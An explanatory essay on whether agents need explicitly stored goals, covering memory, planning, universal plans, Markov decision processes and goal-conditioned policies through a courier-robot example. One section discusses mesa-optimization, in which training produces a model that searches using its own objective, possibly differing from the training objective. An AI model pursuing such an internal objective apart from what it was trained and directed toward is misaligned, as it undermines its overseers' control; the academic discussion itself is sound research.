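# Do Agents Need Stored Goals? Explicit Goal Representations and Single-Pass Policies

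## What counts as a stored goal

In the broad sense used in philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a delivery robot or a person. People explain and predict what agents do by crediting them with goals. Someone who knows that a traveller wants to reach Lyon can guess which train she will board. It is much less clear what "goal" refers to inside the agent. The traveller presumably keeps a destination in mind and picks her actions because they lead there. A simpler agent might have only a rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it, and still reach Lyon. It is an old question about human action whether a remembered destination lets an agent do anything that a good enough rule alone would not. It is now an engineering question too, because language models carry out tasks over many steps,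 and the people who run them would like to know whether the models contain goals that can be found and perhaps changed.

### Policies, passes and memory

The rule is called a *policy*. It maps what an agent observes, and anything it remembers, to an action. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, use the standard notation π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The state is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. For a small problem, the policy can be a table with one row per state. In most current systems it is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights are set during training and then usually stay fixed while the agent acts.

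A *single pass* is one run of such a network from input to output. The layers run in order, so a network with 24 layers performs 24 sequential rounds of computation, however hard the problem is. Researchers call an agent *memoryless*, or reactive, if it chooses each action from the present observation and keeps nothing afterwards. *Memory* is whatever the agent writes at one step and reads at a later one. With memory m and observation o, the policy becomes π(a | o, m), and the agent needs another rule to update m after each step.

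A *goal representation* is an internal state that specifies an outcome and helps select actions that lead to it. A robot's log of last week's deliveries doesn't qualify, because it doesn't help select actions. Nor does a low-battery signal that slows the motors, because it doesn't specify an outcome. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that goals combine with knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Habits do not adjust in this way, so psychologists test for the difference by moving the water in a maze and watching whether a rat that has had only a little training still runs to the old place. If it stops doing so, they count that as evidence for a goal representation.

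A *persistent goal*, finally, is a goal representation that the agent carries from one decision to the next instead of working it out again.

### Explicit is not the same as persistent

Whether a goal is explicit and whether it persists between decisions are separate questions, though people who ask whether an agent "really has" a goal often conflate them. A goal is *explicit* if it sits in an identifiable part of the system and can change independently of the rest. Researchers check this with an intervention test, in which they alter that part and see whether behaviour redirects to the new outcome. An *implicit* goal is an outcome that behaviour tends towards although no separate part specifies it. If a goal doesn't persist between decisions, the agent recomputes it each time.

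*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the rules to search possible continuations for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then adapts at once, but the table becomes useless. Shah uses the example to show what it means for behaviour to generalise as we would expect from an agent with a goal. It also shows that an explicit goal need not persist, since the searching program can read the winning condition afresh at every move and discard it afterwards.

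A goal can also persist without being explicitly represented. Suppose a network with internal memory receives an address once and then drives to it. The network may spread the address over hundreds of numbers that also encode its position and the nearby walls. The address persists from step to step, but an engineer may not be able to edit it without disturbing everything else those numbers encode.

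Some agents have neither property. One example, from a discussion under the online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, is a robot that keeps its right hand on the wall of a maze, which leads it to the exit if all the walls connect. A participant finds the robot "somewhat goal-directed" although it has no model of the maze. Nothing in the robot specifies the exit either. Another participant replies that goal-directedness lies on a spectrum, which seems right for behaviour but does not settle what is stored.

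### Where a goal can be held

A goal may be encoded in the *weights*. A robot trained only on deliveries to one house will go to that house, and changing its destination requires retraining. Weights can encode an implicit goal or, in principle, a search procedure with its own objective. The safety literature calls such a procedure a mesa-optimizer.

A goal may be stored in the input, like a label on a parcel or an instruction in a language model's prompt. A policy that takes a description of the goal as part of its input is a *goal-conditioned policy*. Changing the description is an easy way to redirect the policy, but the policy loses the goal if the description disappears.

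A goal can also be stored in a third place, a network's *recurrent activations*. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output, and a recurrent network feeds some of them back to itself at the next step. A related design gives the network a separate block of memory. *Memory Augmented Control Networks* (2017) describes a recurrent controller that learns to write to and read from such a block, so the designer does not have to decide in advance what to store.

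The last place a goal can be stored is *text that the agent rereads*. A language model produces its output over many passes, and each pass takes the earlier output as input. A model that writes "deliver to the red door" in its chain of thought, the text it produces before an answer, can act on that line many passes later. People use shopping lists in the same way.

These places can hold conflicting goals. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a map of a small maze and told it to walk to a goal square. In one version the maze also contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with an association from training, where keys usually mean progress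 in a game, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, the input contained one target while the weights biased the model towards another.

A model can also have information without using it. When the same researchers hid most of the maze and gave the model the full conversation history, it walked into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next move. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking made most of the same mistakes. These were informal trials, and more capable models have come out since, but the results give reason not to assume that a line of text guides what a model does just because it is present.

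### Target states and measures of success

"Goal" is also ambiguous in a way that inspecting the agent's internals can't resolve. It can mean a *target state*, a condition of the world that the agent is trying to bring about, such as the parcel being at the right door. Classical planning programs treat a goal this way, as a test that each state of the world passes or fails. "Goal" can also mean a *measure of success*, which assigns a number to how well things are going. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward, uses a reward function as this measure.

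In simple cases, increasing value is the same as approaching a goal. *A space of goals* (2021) describes a grid on which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal square. The value of a square is the best total the agent can get from there, which is minus its distance from the goal. An agent five steps away has a value of −5, and this rises towards 0 as it gets closer.

Unlike a bare target, a measure of success can rank two routes that both reach the target and determine what the agent should do if the door turns out to be unreachable. Abel and Ho stress that the numbers in a measure are partly arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding ten to all of them leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. They also report a theorem by Abel and other collaborators that for any finite problem of this kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable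 ones that no reward function based only on the most recent state can express.

The finished agent also need not contain the measure. A trainer can use reward to adjust a robot's weights and then switch the reward off, and the robot will keep heading for the places where it used to earn reward. Such an agent might store a target but no measure, or it might store neither.

### A courier on a grid

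A small example can illustrate most of the dispute about stored goals. A courier robot on a 10-by-10 grid moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. It always has access to its current position, and it must deliver a parcel to an address, which is one of the 100 cells.

In the first case, the robot can see the address on the parcel at every step, so it needs no memory. It moves left or right until it reaches the address's column, then up or down until it reaches the row. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible mazes partly to remove memory as a factor in the experiment. Memory could still be useful if obstacles meant that finding a route took a lot of computation. A robot that stored its plan would work out the route once, while one that replanned at every step could do so 18 times between opposite corners, even on the shortest possible route.

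**In the second case, the robot hears the address once and can't access it again.** Two deliveries can then look the same from the middle of the grid, even though one requires a step left and the other a step right. A memoryless policy has to treat them the same, so it must get some deliveries wrong or waste steps. To tell 100 addresses apart, the robot has to carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, which means 7 whole bits, because 6 can distinguish only 64 cells.

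In a well-known reinforcement learning problem of this kind, a cart shuttles along a corridor between a loading and an unloading station. The cells of the corridor all look the same whether the cart is full or empty. *Learning Policies with External Memory* shows that one bit of memory is enough. The cart sets the bit at one station and uses it to choose its direction until it reaches the other. A fixed window of recent observations is a poor substitute, and in the experiments of *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) it did clearly worse than more selective memories. In *Learning from Scarce Experience*, memoryless policies learned faster on a version of the cart problem but levelled off at a much lower score.

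An engineer could label the cart's bit "I am loaded", a fact about the past, or "go and unload", a goal, and the cart would behave the same either way. The courier's seven bits can likewise be read as the address it heard or as the place it is going.

**Case three: two parcels are equally good.** A robot needs one of two parcels and stands midway between them, four cells from each along the same row. Before every step it estimates both distances again and moves towards the parcel that seems nearer. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two cells. The first step is equally likely to go either way. It leaves one parcel three cells away and the other five, but the new estimates rank them wrongly about 24 per cent of the time, and the robot then turns round. On average it needs 4.9 steps instead of four. If the errors are so large that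 the estimates are useless, it moves at random and needs 16 steps on average. A robot that stores its first choice, which takes one bit, always needs four.

*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment based on Buridan's ass, the animal that starves between two equal piles of hay. Fifty students steered a figure on a 15 by 15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants, with instructions to use as few steps as possible. In the last trial, as soon as a student's move revealed a choice, the program pushed the figure back so that the other restaurant was nearer. Thirty-five of the fifty still went to the one they had first chosen. A standard model that picks actions by expected reward and has no record of earlier choices switched restaurants in all 50 runs of the same trial.

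Unlike the courier, the model did not dither. It calculated the distances exactly and had noise only in its choice of action, so a step towards one restaurant made that restaurant the better option. In 92 per cent of the earlier trials, where the pushes were random, it ended at the restaurant it had first approached, compared with 96 per cent for the students. Most of the information about which restaurant it had been approaching was in its position on the grid. The students' persistence in the last trial made them take extra steps.

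Memory therefore saves computation when the address is visible, preserves information when the address is hidden, and keeps behaviour consistent when two options are close. It is indispensable only when the address is hidden. A courier with no memory could avoid dithering between two parcels by always going for the left-hand one, though this means a longer walk whenever the right-hand one is nearer.

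There are three competing positions on this. The first is that goals must be stored, because an agent cannot reliably pursue a distant outcome through changing circumstances unless something inside it represents that outcome and continues to guide its actions. The second is that a goal is one more state variable. If the agent's memory counts as part of the situation (the *augmented state*), an ordinary memoryless policy can do everything the goal was supposed to do. *The act of remembering* (2020) states this result for any memory that is expressive enough. The third, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, is that goals only describe behaviour. On this view, calling an agent goal-directed describes how well an observer's model fits it, not an objectively measurable property.

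## The case for storing goals

People who hold that goals must be stored can point to three facts: deliberation takes time, an outcome is often much shorter to describe than the routes that lead to it, and a table with a response for every possible situation would be impossibly large. These facts do not all support the same conclusion. An agent might need memory, or it might need *search*, which means generating candidate actions or plans and comparing them, but needing either is different from needing a goal stored separately from the rest of the agent.

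### Deliberation takes time

In decision theory, a rational agent picks the available course of action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Real agents need time to work this out, and the world can change in the meantime. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes a design for such agents in which plans serve mainly to reduce how much thinking the agent still has to do.

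Someone who has decided to read a particular book today no longer weighs up everything else she could do with the day. Her plan leaves her with a narrower question, how to get the book, and she compares the library with the bookshop. If she chooses the bookshop, she then works out how to get there, and later how to pay. Working out these steps is called means-end reasoning. The plan starts out incomplete because details fixed far in advance often turn out to be useless, and she fills it in as she goes.

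The plan also rules out options through a *compatibility filter*, which checks each new option against the agent's existing plans and discards any that conflict. If she means to pay for the book in cash, the filter discards a lunch that would use up all her cash. If she has only decided to buy the book somehow, the filter keeps the lunch, because she could pay by card. The agent then deliberates only about the remaining options, weighing them against each other. The filter is worth having only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, and Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter may let through some options that conflict and block some that don't.

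Keeping earlier decisions fixed can greatly reduce how much there is to consider. A day with ten decisions and five options for each has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations. Someone who makes the decisions one at a time and sticks to each considers at most 50 options, though she may miss the best combination.

An agent that never reconsidered its plans would do badly in a world it can't fully predict, so the design includes a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option that conflicts with its current plan. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with Rosie, a robot that sets off to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. In one scenario, Rosie arrives to find that the contrast is simply off, and reconsidering saves a tube. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie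 spends more time working this out than the improvement is worth.

No setting of the override avoids both kinds of mistake, because a robot that reconsiders more readily misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time. Requiring the robot to deliberate only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change doesn't help, since a robot that could tell this in advance could skip the deliberation and switch plans straight away. The best setting depends on how fast the world changes, and other researchers later measured this relationship in a simulated world called Tileworld.

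Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, used formal logic to define when an agent should give up a goal. Their "persistent goal" requires more than carrying a goal from one decision to the next. The agent must believe that the outcome does not hold yet, must have chosen to make it hold later, and must keep to this choice until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. It may also stop if the reason for the goal no longer applies. A courier robot may therefore stop when it believes it has delivered the parcel, when it learns that the house has burned down, or when the customer cancels the order, but not just because another errand looks attractive. These conditions concern the agent's beliefs, so a courier that misreads a door number can follow them and still leave the parcel at the wrong house.

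Cohen and Levesque also show how an agent can foresee a side effect without intending it. The courier knows that the trip will drain its battery, but it does nothing if the battery somehow stays full. If the parcel falls off, the courier goes back for it. Munindar Singh found inconsistencies in their logic and showed that it permits some absurd cases, and others have revised it in response. The practical problem is still real, because agents written in some planning languages have kept pursuing goals that they had already achieved or that had become impossible.

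An example from *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) helps show how much of this requires a stored goal. The paper gives it in symbols, but it could describe a robot that has to open a door in a room with a lamp. The lamp has no effect on the door. If the lamp is on, the robot's planning program proposes switching it off and then opening the door. If the lamp is off, the program proposes switching it on first. Both plans work, but a robot that replans after each action will switch the lamp off and on forever. It would open the door if it kept either plan for two steps.

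The robot failed because it had no stored plan, even though its goal was available at every step. Jonsson and Backstrom prove that a program can reach the goal without storing a plan if it replans at every step and always finds a shortest plan, since each action then leaves one fewer to take. For some problems, however, finding a shortest plan may be much harder than finding any plan.

An agent that deliberates under time pressure has good reason to store something. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, it also has reason to store its plan in a separate, readable form, because several components use it. The means-end reasoner checks what the plan still lacks, and the filter checks what the plan excludes. This reason is weaker for a network that does all these jobs at once.

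An agent can also save time by having its responses ready. A single pass through a network takes the same time whether or not the agent has committed to anything. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, and separately Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, were already compiling an agent's knowledge in advance so that it didn't have to reason explicitly while acting. If this approach can work for every task, agents don't need to store goals to save time on deliberation. That depends on how large a ready-made policy has to be.

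### Outcomes can be shorter than routes

A courier crossing a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one can take any of 48,620 shortest routes, or any of an unlimited number of routes with detours. A seven-bit address is enough to specify the destination they all share. This suggests that goal representations might arise when an outcome is simpler to specify than an equivalent set of constraints on the steps in between. The advantage grows with the length of the task, because longer tasks have many more possible routes while the description of the destination stays the same length. An agent that stores a goal also needs a procedure for turning the description into actions.

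In a small enough world, an agent gains little from storing a goal. A player of noughts and crosses can play perfectly with a handful of local rules, such as blocking any line the opponent is about to complete. In larger games, rules about the next move miss too much, and reasoning from the outcome works better unless it takes more computation than the player has. When computation is limited, the best approach is usually to combine rules of thumb for judging intermediate positions with some search to connect them. Part of this account is true by definition, since it comes close to defining a goal as whatever makes the short description possible. It is still an open question at what point reasoning from the outcome becomes better than local rules for a given agent and task.

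A more specific version of the argument concerns what training produces. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the word "mesa-optimization" for the case in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*, and they call a model it produces a *mesa-optimizer* if that model runs a search of its own. The idea matters for safety because the model's objective may differ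 from the one used in training.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, argues that training might produce models that search for actions using an objective, because search can compress a complicated policy. Some tasks call for a very complicated policy, while training algorithms tend to favour simpler learned algorithms. Search is a simple way to encode a complicated policy because the model needs to contain only a method for finding good actions, not the actions themselves. The model needs even less information in advance if it can work out the important features of its environment while it runs. Training may therefore produce a search procedure with an objective without anyone intending it.

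The main objection to this argument is that it relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. The usual formal measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, regardless of how long that program takes to run. One of the shortest possible sorting programs shuffles the list until it is in order. To sort ten different cards, it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

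Gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The network can do only a fixed amount of computation in a single pass, but modern networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. They therefore have plenty of room for a long list of direct responses and very little for a long computation. A search inside the network uses layers and working memory that could have improved those responses, so there is no general reason to expect gradient descent to favor it. Evolution, the usual example of a process that did produce optimizers, had to fit its instructions into a small genome, and current training methods have no comparable limit.

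Even if an agent's behaviour has a short description, the agent may not contain that description. Suppose a 50,000-byte program trains a chess network with a billion bytes of weights by making it play against itself. In principle, the program is a complete description of how the network plays, since anybody could run it again and get the same network. But the network chooses its moves with its weights, which need not contain anything as compact as "find a move that leads to checkmate".

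Defenders of the compression argument reply that search does not have to mean trying thousands of candidates. People who solve hard problems consider only a few dozen possibilities directly and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. This makes search seem to require less computation, but it also stretches the meaning of the word, since some methods, such as solving simultaneous equations by elimination, find the answer without comparing candidates. The defenders have a better case in environments with few regularities. A network that must solve a new random maze every time has no shortcuts to memorise, and even a sceptic can accept that training might then produce search. How much search the network can do in a single pass depends on its computational limits.

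None of this affects an agent that has a goal but doesn't search. A thermostat just compares the room's temperature with the one set on its dial. That setting is an explicit goal, and turning the dial redirects the heating. The courier can be equally simple. A table for it would need 10,000 rows, one for each combination of 100 positions and 100 addresses, while its column-then-row rule takes a couple of lines. The rule is shorter only because it can compare the courier's position with the address. Since the address can stay on the parcel, this compression is a reason to use a description of the outcome, but it doesn't by itself require the courier to remember one.

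### A complete table is too large

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg attacked the idea of working out every response in advance. Marcel Schoppers had suggested that a robot could deal with an unpredictable world by looking up its current situation and taking the action listed for it, a scheme he called a *universal plan*. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions, which are actions the robot can carry out immediately and do not include stopping to think.

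With 60 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁶⁰ possible situations, so the table needs about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ rows. At one byte per row, it would take up more than a million terabytes, and every extra feature would double its size.

The argument covers electronic circuits as well as tables, which are a wasteful way to write functions down. Suppose the robot has n yes-or-no sensors and only has to decide whether to act. Each of the 2ⁿ situations can get either answer, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. A circuit consists of gates, each with two inputs and one of 16 possible types. Ginsberg counts at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ different circuits with g gates. Every plan can have a circuit only if there are at least as many circuits as plans, which requires g to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. With 60 sensors, g is about 10¹⁶. Some plans have much smaller circuits, but they are a vanishingly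 small fraction of the total.

One of his examples is a robot that has to stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9!, or 362,880, situations to cover. A modern computer could easily store that many rows, but the number grows very quickly with more blocks. Another example shows why the right response can be hard to summarise. Someone is trying to put one block on top of another, but a baby keeps moving the first block while the person fetches the second. After a while, the person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. The choice depends on several things, including whose baby it is.

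Ginsberg accepts that agents can prepare for likely situations, and he thinks an approximate table is fine for walking or playing a video game. But he insists that an agent must be able to reason at run time to cope with the rest. He also sees that his argument might rule out planners, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. If counting circuits showed that no compact policy could handle a large world, it would show the same for planners. He answers that people evidently can solve problems by figuring out what to do, and that this works because the world is fairly predictable.

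Chapman (1989) based his reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, on this concession. He argued that counting circuits is informative about arbitrary functions, but useful functions are not arbitrary. The same counting argument would imply that vision is impossible, because an image has so many pixels. A policy, he said, can exploit any regularities in the world that a planner can.

To demonstrate this, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem, copying any stack of labelled blocks it can see. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and a circuit of only 152 gates makes its decisions. A separate visual system keeps a few markers on points in the scene, and the circuit moves these markers. Blockhead first finds the bottom block of the stack it is copying. It then looks for another block with the same label, moves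 whatever is on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and goes on to the next one up. It never has to identify the blocks it moves to the table, so it can treat vast numbers of arrangements alike.

The figure of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which reads the blocks' positions directly from the computer's records instead of interpreting an image. Ginsberg had criticized a similar shortcut by Nils Nilsson, whose universal plan could spell "fruitcake" only because it had a special sensor that reported how much of the word was complete. This criticism applies less to Blockhead because its visual operations are general, such as finding a block with a given label or moving a marker up by one block. Chapman argues that human vision has equivalents for all of them except reading letters.

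Blockhead does have some memory, because its markers stay in place from one step to the next. Chapman gives this as a second reason why the counting argument fails. He cites work by John Tsotsos showing that a small amount of memory can cut the circuitry needed for vision from an exponential to a linear function of the number of pixels. The marker on the block to be copied next serves as something like a subgoal. But no part of Blockhead describes the finished copy. The word to spell is in the original stack, and the aim of copying it is built into the wiring. It is easy to give Blockhead a new word, but getting it to sort the blocks by letter would require a new circuit.

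Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended his proposal as a trade of space for time. A robot with a cache, or store of ready answers, responds faster on average but needs more memory. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he measured how much more. A world of N blocks has about Nᴺ states, but the universal plans he examined grew only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans grow more slowly than the number of states because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, move it to the table" covers every pair of blocks, so the plan needs no separate entry for each pair.

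In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguishes plans that prescribe an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had only ever objected to the first kind, so the two sides were closer by the end of the exchange than they had first appeared.

Jonsson and Backstrom give strong reason to think that some planning problems lack the structure needed for a compact policy. They call a universal plan small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, and complete if it reaches the goal whenever this is possible. They then translate a standard hard puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to set n switches so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition requires at least one of three switches to be in the position stated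 for it. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions, so the difficulty does not come from the length of the plans. If small, fast and complete universal plans existed for these problems, there would be an efficient way to solve the puzzle, and a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most computer scientists do not believe happens.

The problem disappears if the agent can be either large or slow. An enormous decision tree can look up the right action quickly. A small program can take as long as it needs to find a shortest plan, output the first action, discard the rest and start again at the next step. This program searches a great deal but keeps nothing from one decision to the next, so the hard cases require either search or a great deal of space. These cases could not have shown a need for memory between decisions, because Ginsberg assumes from the start that the sensors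 always reveal enough to determine the right action, and universal plans as Jonsson and Backstrom define them take the complete state of the world as input.

The counting argument does support a separate goal in one respect, because each universal plan is for a single goal. If a robot with 60 features could be ordered to make any one of them true, it would need 60 tables of 2⁶⁰ rows each. Jonsson and Backstrom's small, slow program takes the goal as an input and stays the same size whatever the goal is. The reason to keep the goal separate from the machinery that pursues it is stronger the more often an agent's goals change, and a robot that will only ever have one goal doesn't need the separation.

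## The case that a goal is one more state variable

The courier's column-then-row rule works the same way whether the robot reads the address off the parcel or recalls it from memory, so we can treat position and address as parts of one situation. People who hold that a goal is one more state variable extend this to goals in general. They base their argument on a theorem about when an agent can do without memory.

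### When the present state is enough

The standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for where the agent starts. Its transition probabilities, P(s' | s, a), give the chance of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, and each move has a reward. A discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's score is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

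The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses navigation as an example. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 before that, so a cell d steps away is worth γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, a cell five steps away is worth about 0.59 and one four steps away about 0.66.

Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent sees the state, and the score is a discounted sum, then some policy that looks only at the current state scores at least as well as any policy that uses the history. This policy always takes the same action in a given state.

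The proof starts from the best achievable score V(s) in each state, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ' P(s' | s, a) [r(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

The memoryless policy takes an action that attains this maximum. A policy that remembers everything can use its memory to set the probability of each action, but memory doesn't change where the actions lead. If it takes one step and then plays optimally, its expected return is therefore an average of the values of the available actions, which can't exceed the largest of them. Repeating the argument step by step shows that it can't beat V(s), because discounting shrinks the rewards left after many steps towards zero.

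The theorem can fail if the score is not a discounted sum. Suppose a courier's first job pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the courier then chooses between a second job that pays 0 and one that pays 10. Its score is its average total pay minus the variance. If it always takes the second 10, it averages 15 with a variance of 25, for a score of −10. If it takes the 10 only when the first job paid nothing, its total is always 10 and so is its score, but it has to know what it has already earned to do this. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this need in general for scores of this kind.

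The courier could include its earnings in the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this and shows that, for a class of objectives, a policy that takes the state and a running total as input can perform as well as any policy that takes the whole history. A goal can be added to the state in the same way.

### Adding the goal to the state

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual setup for an agent with many possible goals. Each goal has its own reward function, the goal stays fixed for the whole attempt, and the agent receives both the state and the goal at every step. Schaul and colleagues' *universal value function* estimates the score for any combination of state and goal, so the agent doesn't need a separate value function for each goal.

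The pair (s, g) is the augmented state. For a fixed goal, its transition probabilities are:

P((s', g') | (s, g), a) = P(s' | s, a) if g' = g, and 0 otherwise.

*Evolutionary Stochastic Policy Distillation* (2020) gives the version without chance, in which the action changes s and leaves g alone.

The courier's 100 positions and 100 addresses make 10,000 augmented states, so its 10,000-row table is an ordinary policy for them. The states form 100 separate copies of the grid, each with a different address marked, and no move leads from one copy to another. This larger process is still finite, the robot can see all of it, and the score is a discounted sum, so the theorem applies and there is one fixed table that is optimal for every address. If the robot heard the address only once, its memory supplies that part of the state.

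For an agent that sets its own goals, writing the next goal becomes part of the action. The agent reads (s, g) and chooses a move a together with a new goal h:

P((s', g') | (s, g), (a, h)) = P(s' | s, a) if g' = h, and 0 otherwise.

The courier now has 4 × 100 = 400 actions. Commitment is a pattern in the table. In nearly every row, a committed agent writes back the goal it has just read, and it reconsiders in the rows where it writes a different one. Cohen and Levesque's conditions for giving up a goal also fit into such a table, provided the state includes the agent's beliefs.

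The theorem also limits how much self-set goals can help. The courier needs the customer's address because it affects the reward. But if the agent picks g itself and the reward depends only on the world, the theorem applies to the original process, so some policy that ignores g is optimal. A self-chosen goal can therefore help only if something is hidden from the agent or the agent has limited time to compute or learn.

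### Subpolicies, controllers and reward machines

The same construction covers agents that decide in larger units than single moves. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced *options*, subpolicies that run for a period of time. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy for choosing moves, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A courier might have one option for going to the depot and another for going to the customer. A higher-level policy picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and picks again.

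In a corridor between the depot and the customer, this courier goes west under one option and east under the other, so its position doesn't determine its move. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) notes that this is usually true, even if each option and the policy that picks them look only at the current state. Adding the active option to the state solves the problem. In *SOAC* (2020), the agent keeps its current option with probability 1 − β, where β is the chance that the option ends, and otherwise draws one from the higher-level policy. If β is 0.1 and the higher-level policy would choose the same option half the time, the probability that the agent continues with it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

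*DAC* (2019) rewrites such an agent as two ordinary MDPs, one for choosing options and one for choosing moves, so standard training methods work on both. It also points out that running an option until it stops is similar to choosing an option afresh at every step. Each choice can depend on which option was last active, so an agent can look committed simply because it is very likely to repeat that option.

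A *finite-state controller* applies the idea to memory in general. It has a fixed number of internal states, and after each observation it takes an action and moves to a new internal state. The cart with one bit of memory has a controller with two internal states. A controller with eight internal states on a 100-cell grid gives 800 pairs of cell and internal state, and the current pair determines the probabilities of the next pair.

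Some tasks have stages. Suppose the courier earns its reward at the customer's door only if it has visited the depot first. The reward then depends on the courier's history as well as its position. A *reward machine* tracks the stage of the task with a finite set of states, here "depot not yet visited" and "depot visited". *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that such rewards depend on the past when defined over world states, but not when defined over pairs of world state and machine state. The courier needs 200 such pairs. Reward machines can't express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has ever visited a cell, because they have only finitely many states.

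### Turning intentions into policies

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, applied this kind of reasoning to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents Bratman had in mind. They treat an intention as a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and a plan as a sequence of actions for reaching it.

To extract an intention from a policy, their procedure follows the policy forward from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until it reaches a local maximum in value. That state is the intention, and the actions along the way are the plan. They also prove that an agent's plan will match an optimal policy if the agent always picks the best intention and the best plan, and breaks ties the same way the policy does. These conditions are hard for a BDI agent to meet because it chooses an intention before it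 plans. It would have to know how much effort each outcome would take, and how likely it was, before working out how to reach it.

Conversely, they turn a plan into a policy by giving the states along it rising values. In their example, the three states on a plan's path get the values 1, 2 and 3, and all other states get 0. An agent on the path moves to the state with the next higher value. A standard algorithm then spreads the values to the surrounding states so that an agent knocked off the path can return to it, and later rounds find better routes.

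This policy reflects the agent's intention at one moment and may be wrong as soon as that intention changes. Simari and Parsons therefore work out what the agent would intend in every possible state and record the action it would take there. They describe this mapping as "initially of theoretical interest only", because building it takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. Extracting intentions from an optimal policy has little practical use either, since an agent with such a policy can just follow it. They are more hopeful about coarser plans, such as which rooms to pass through, because these could break a large problem into smaller ones.

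The complete mapping also assumes that the state determines the intention. A robot halfway between two equally good parcels may be committed to either one, depending on what it decided earlier. A single row for that position can't contain both moves, so the state has to include the intention for the robot to keep its commitment.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a short 2026 paper, uses reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman's account more directly. It disputes his claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it makes the agent switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper proposes instead that planning consists of simulating future decisions in a model of the environment. An agent that chooses this way evaluates an outcome by simulating the steps that lead to it, so it selects means and ends together.

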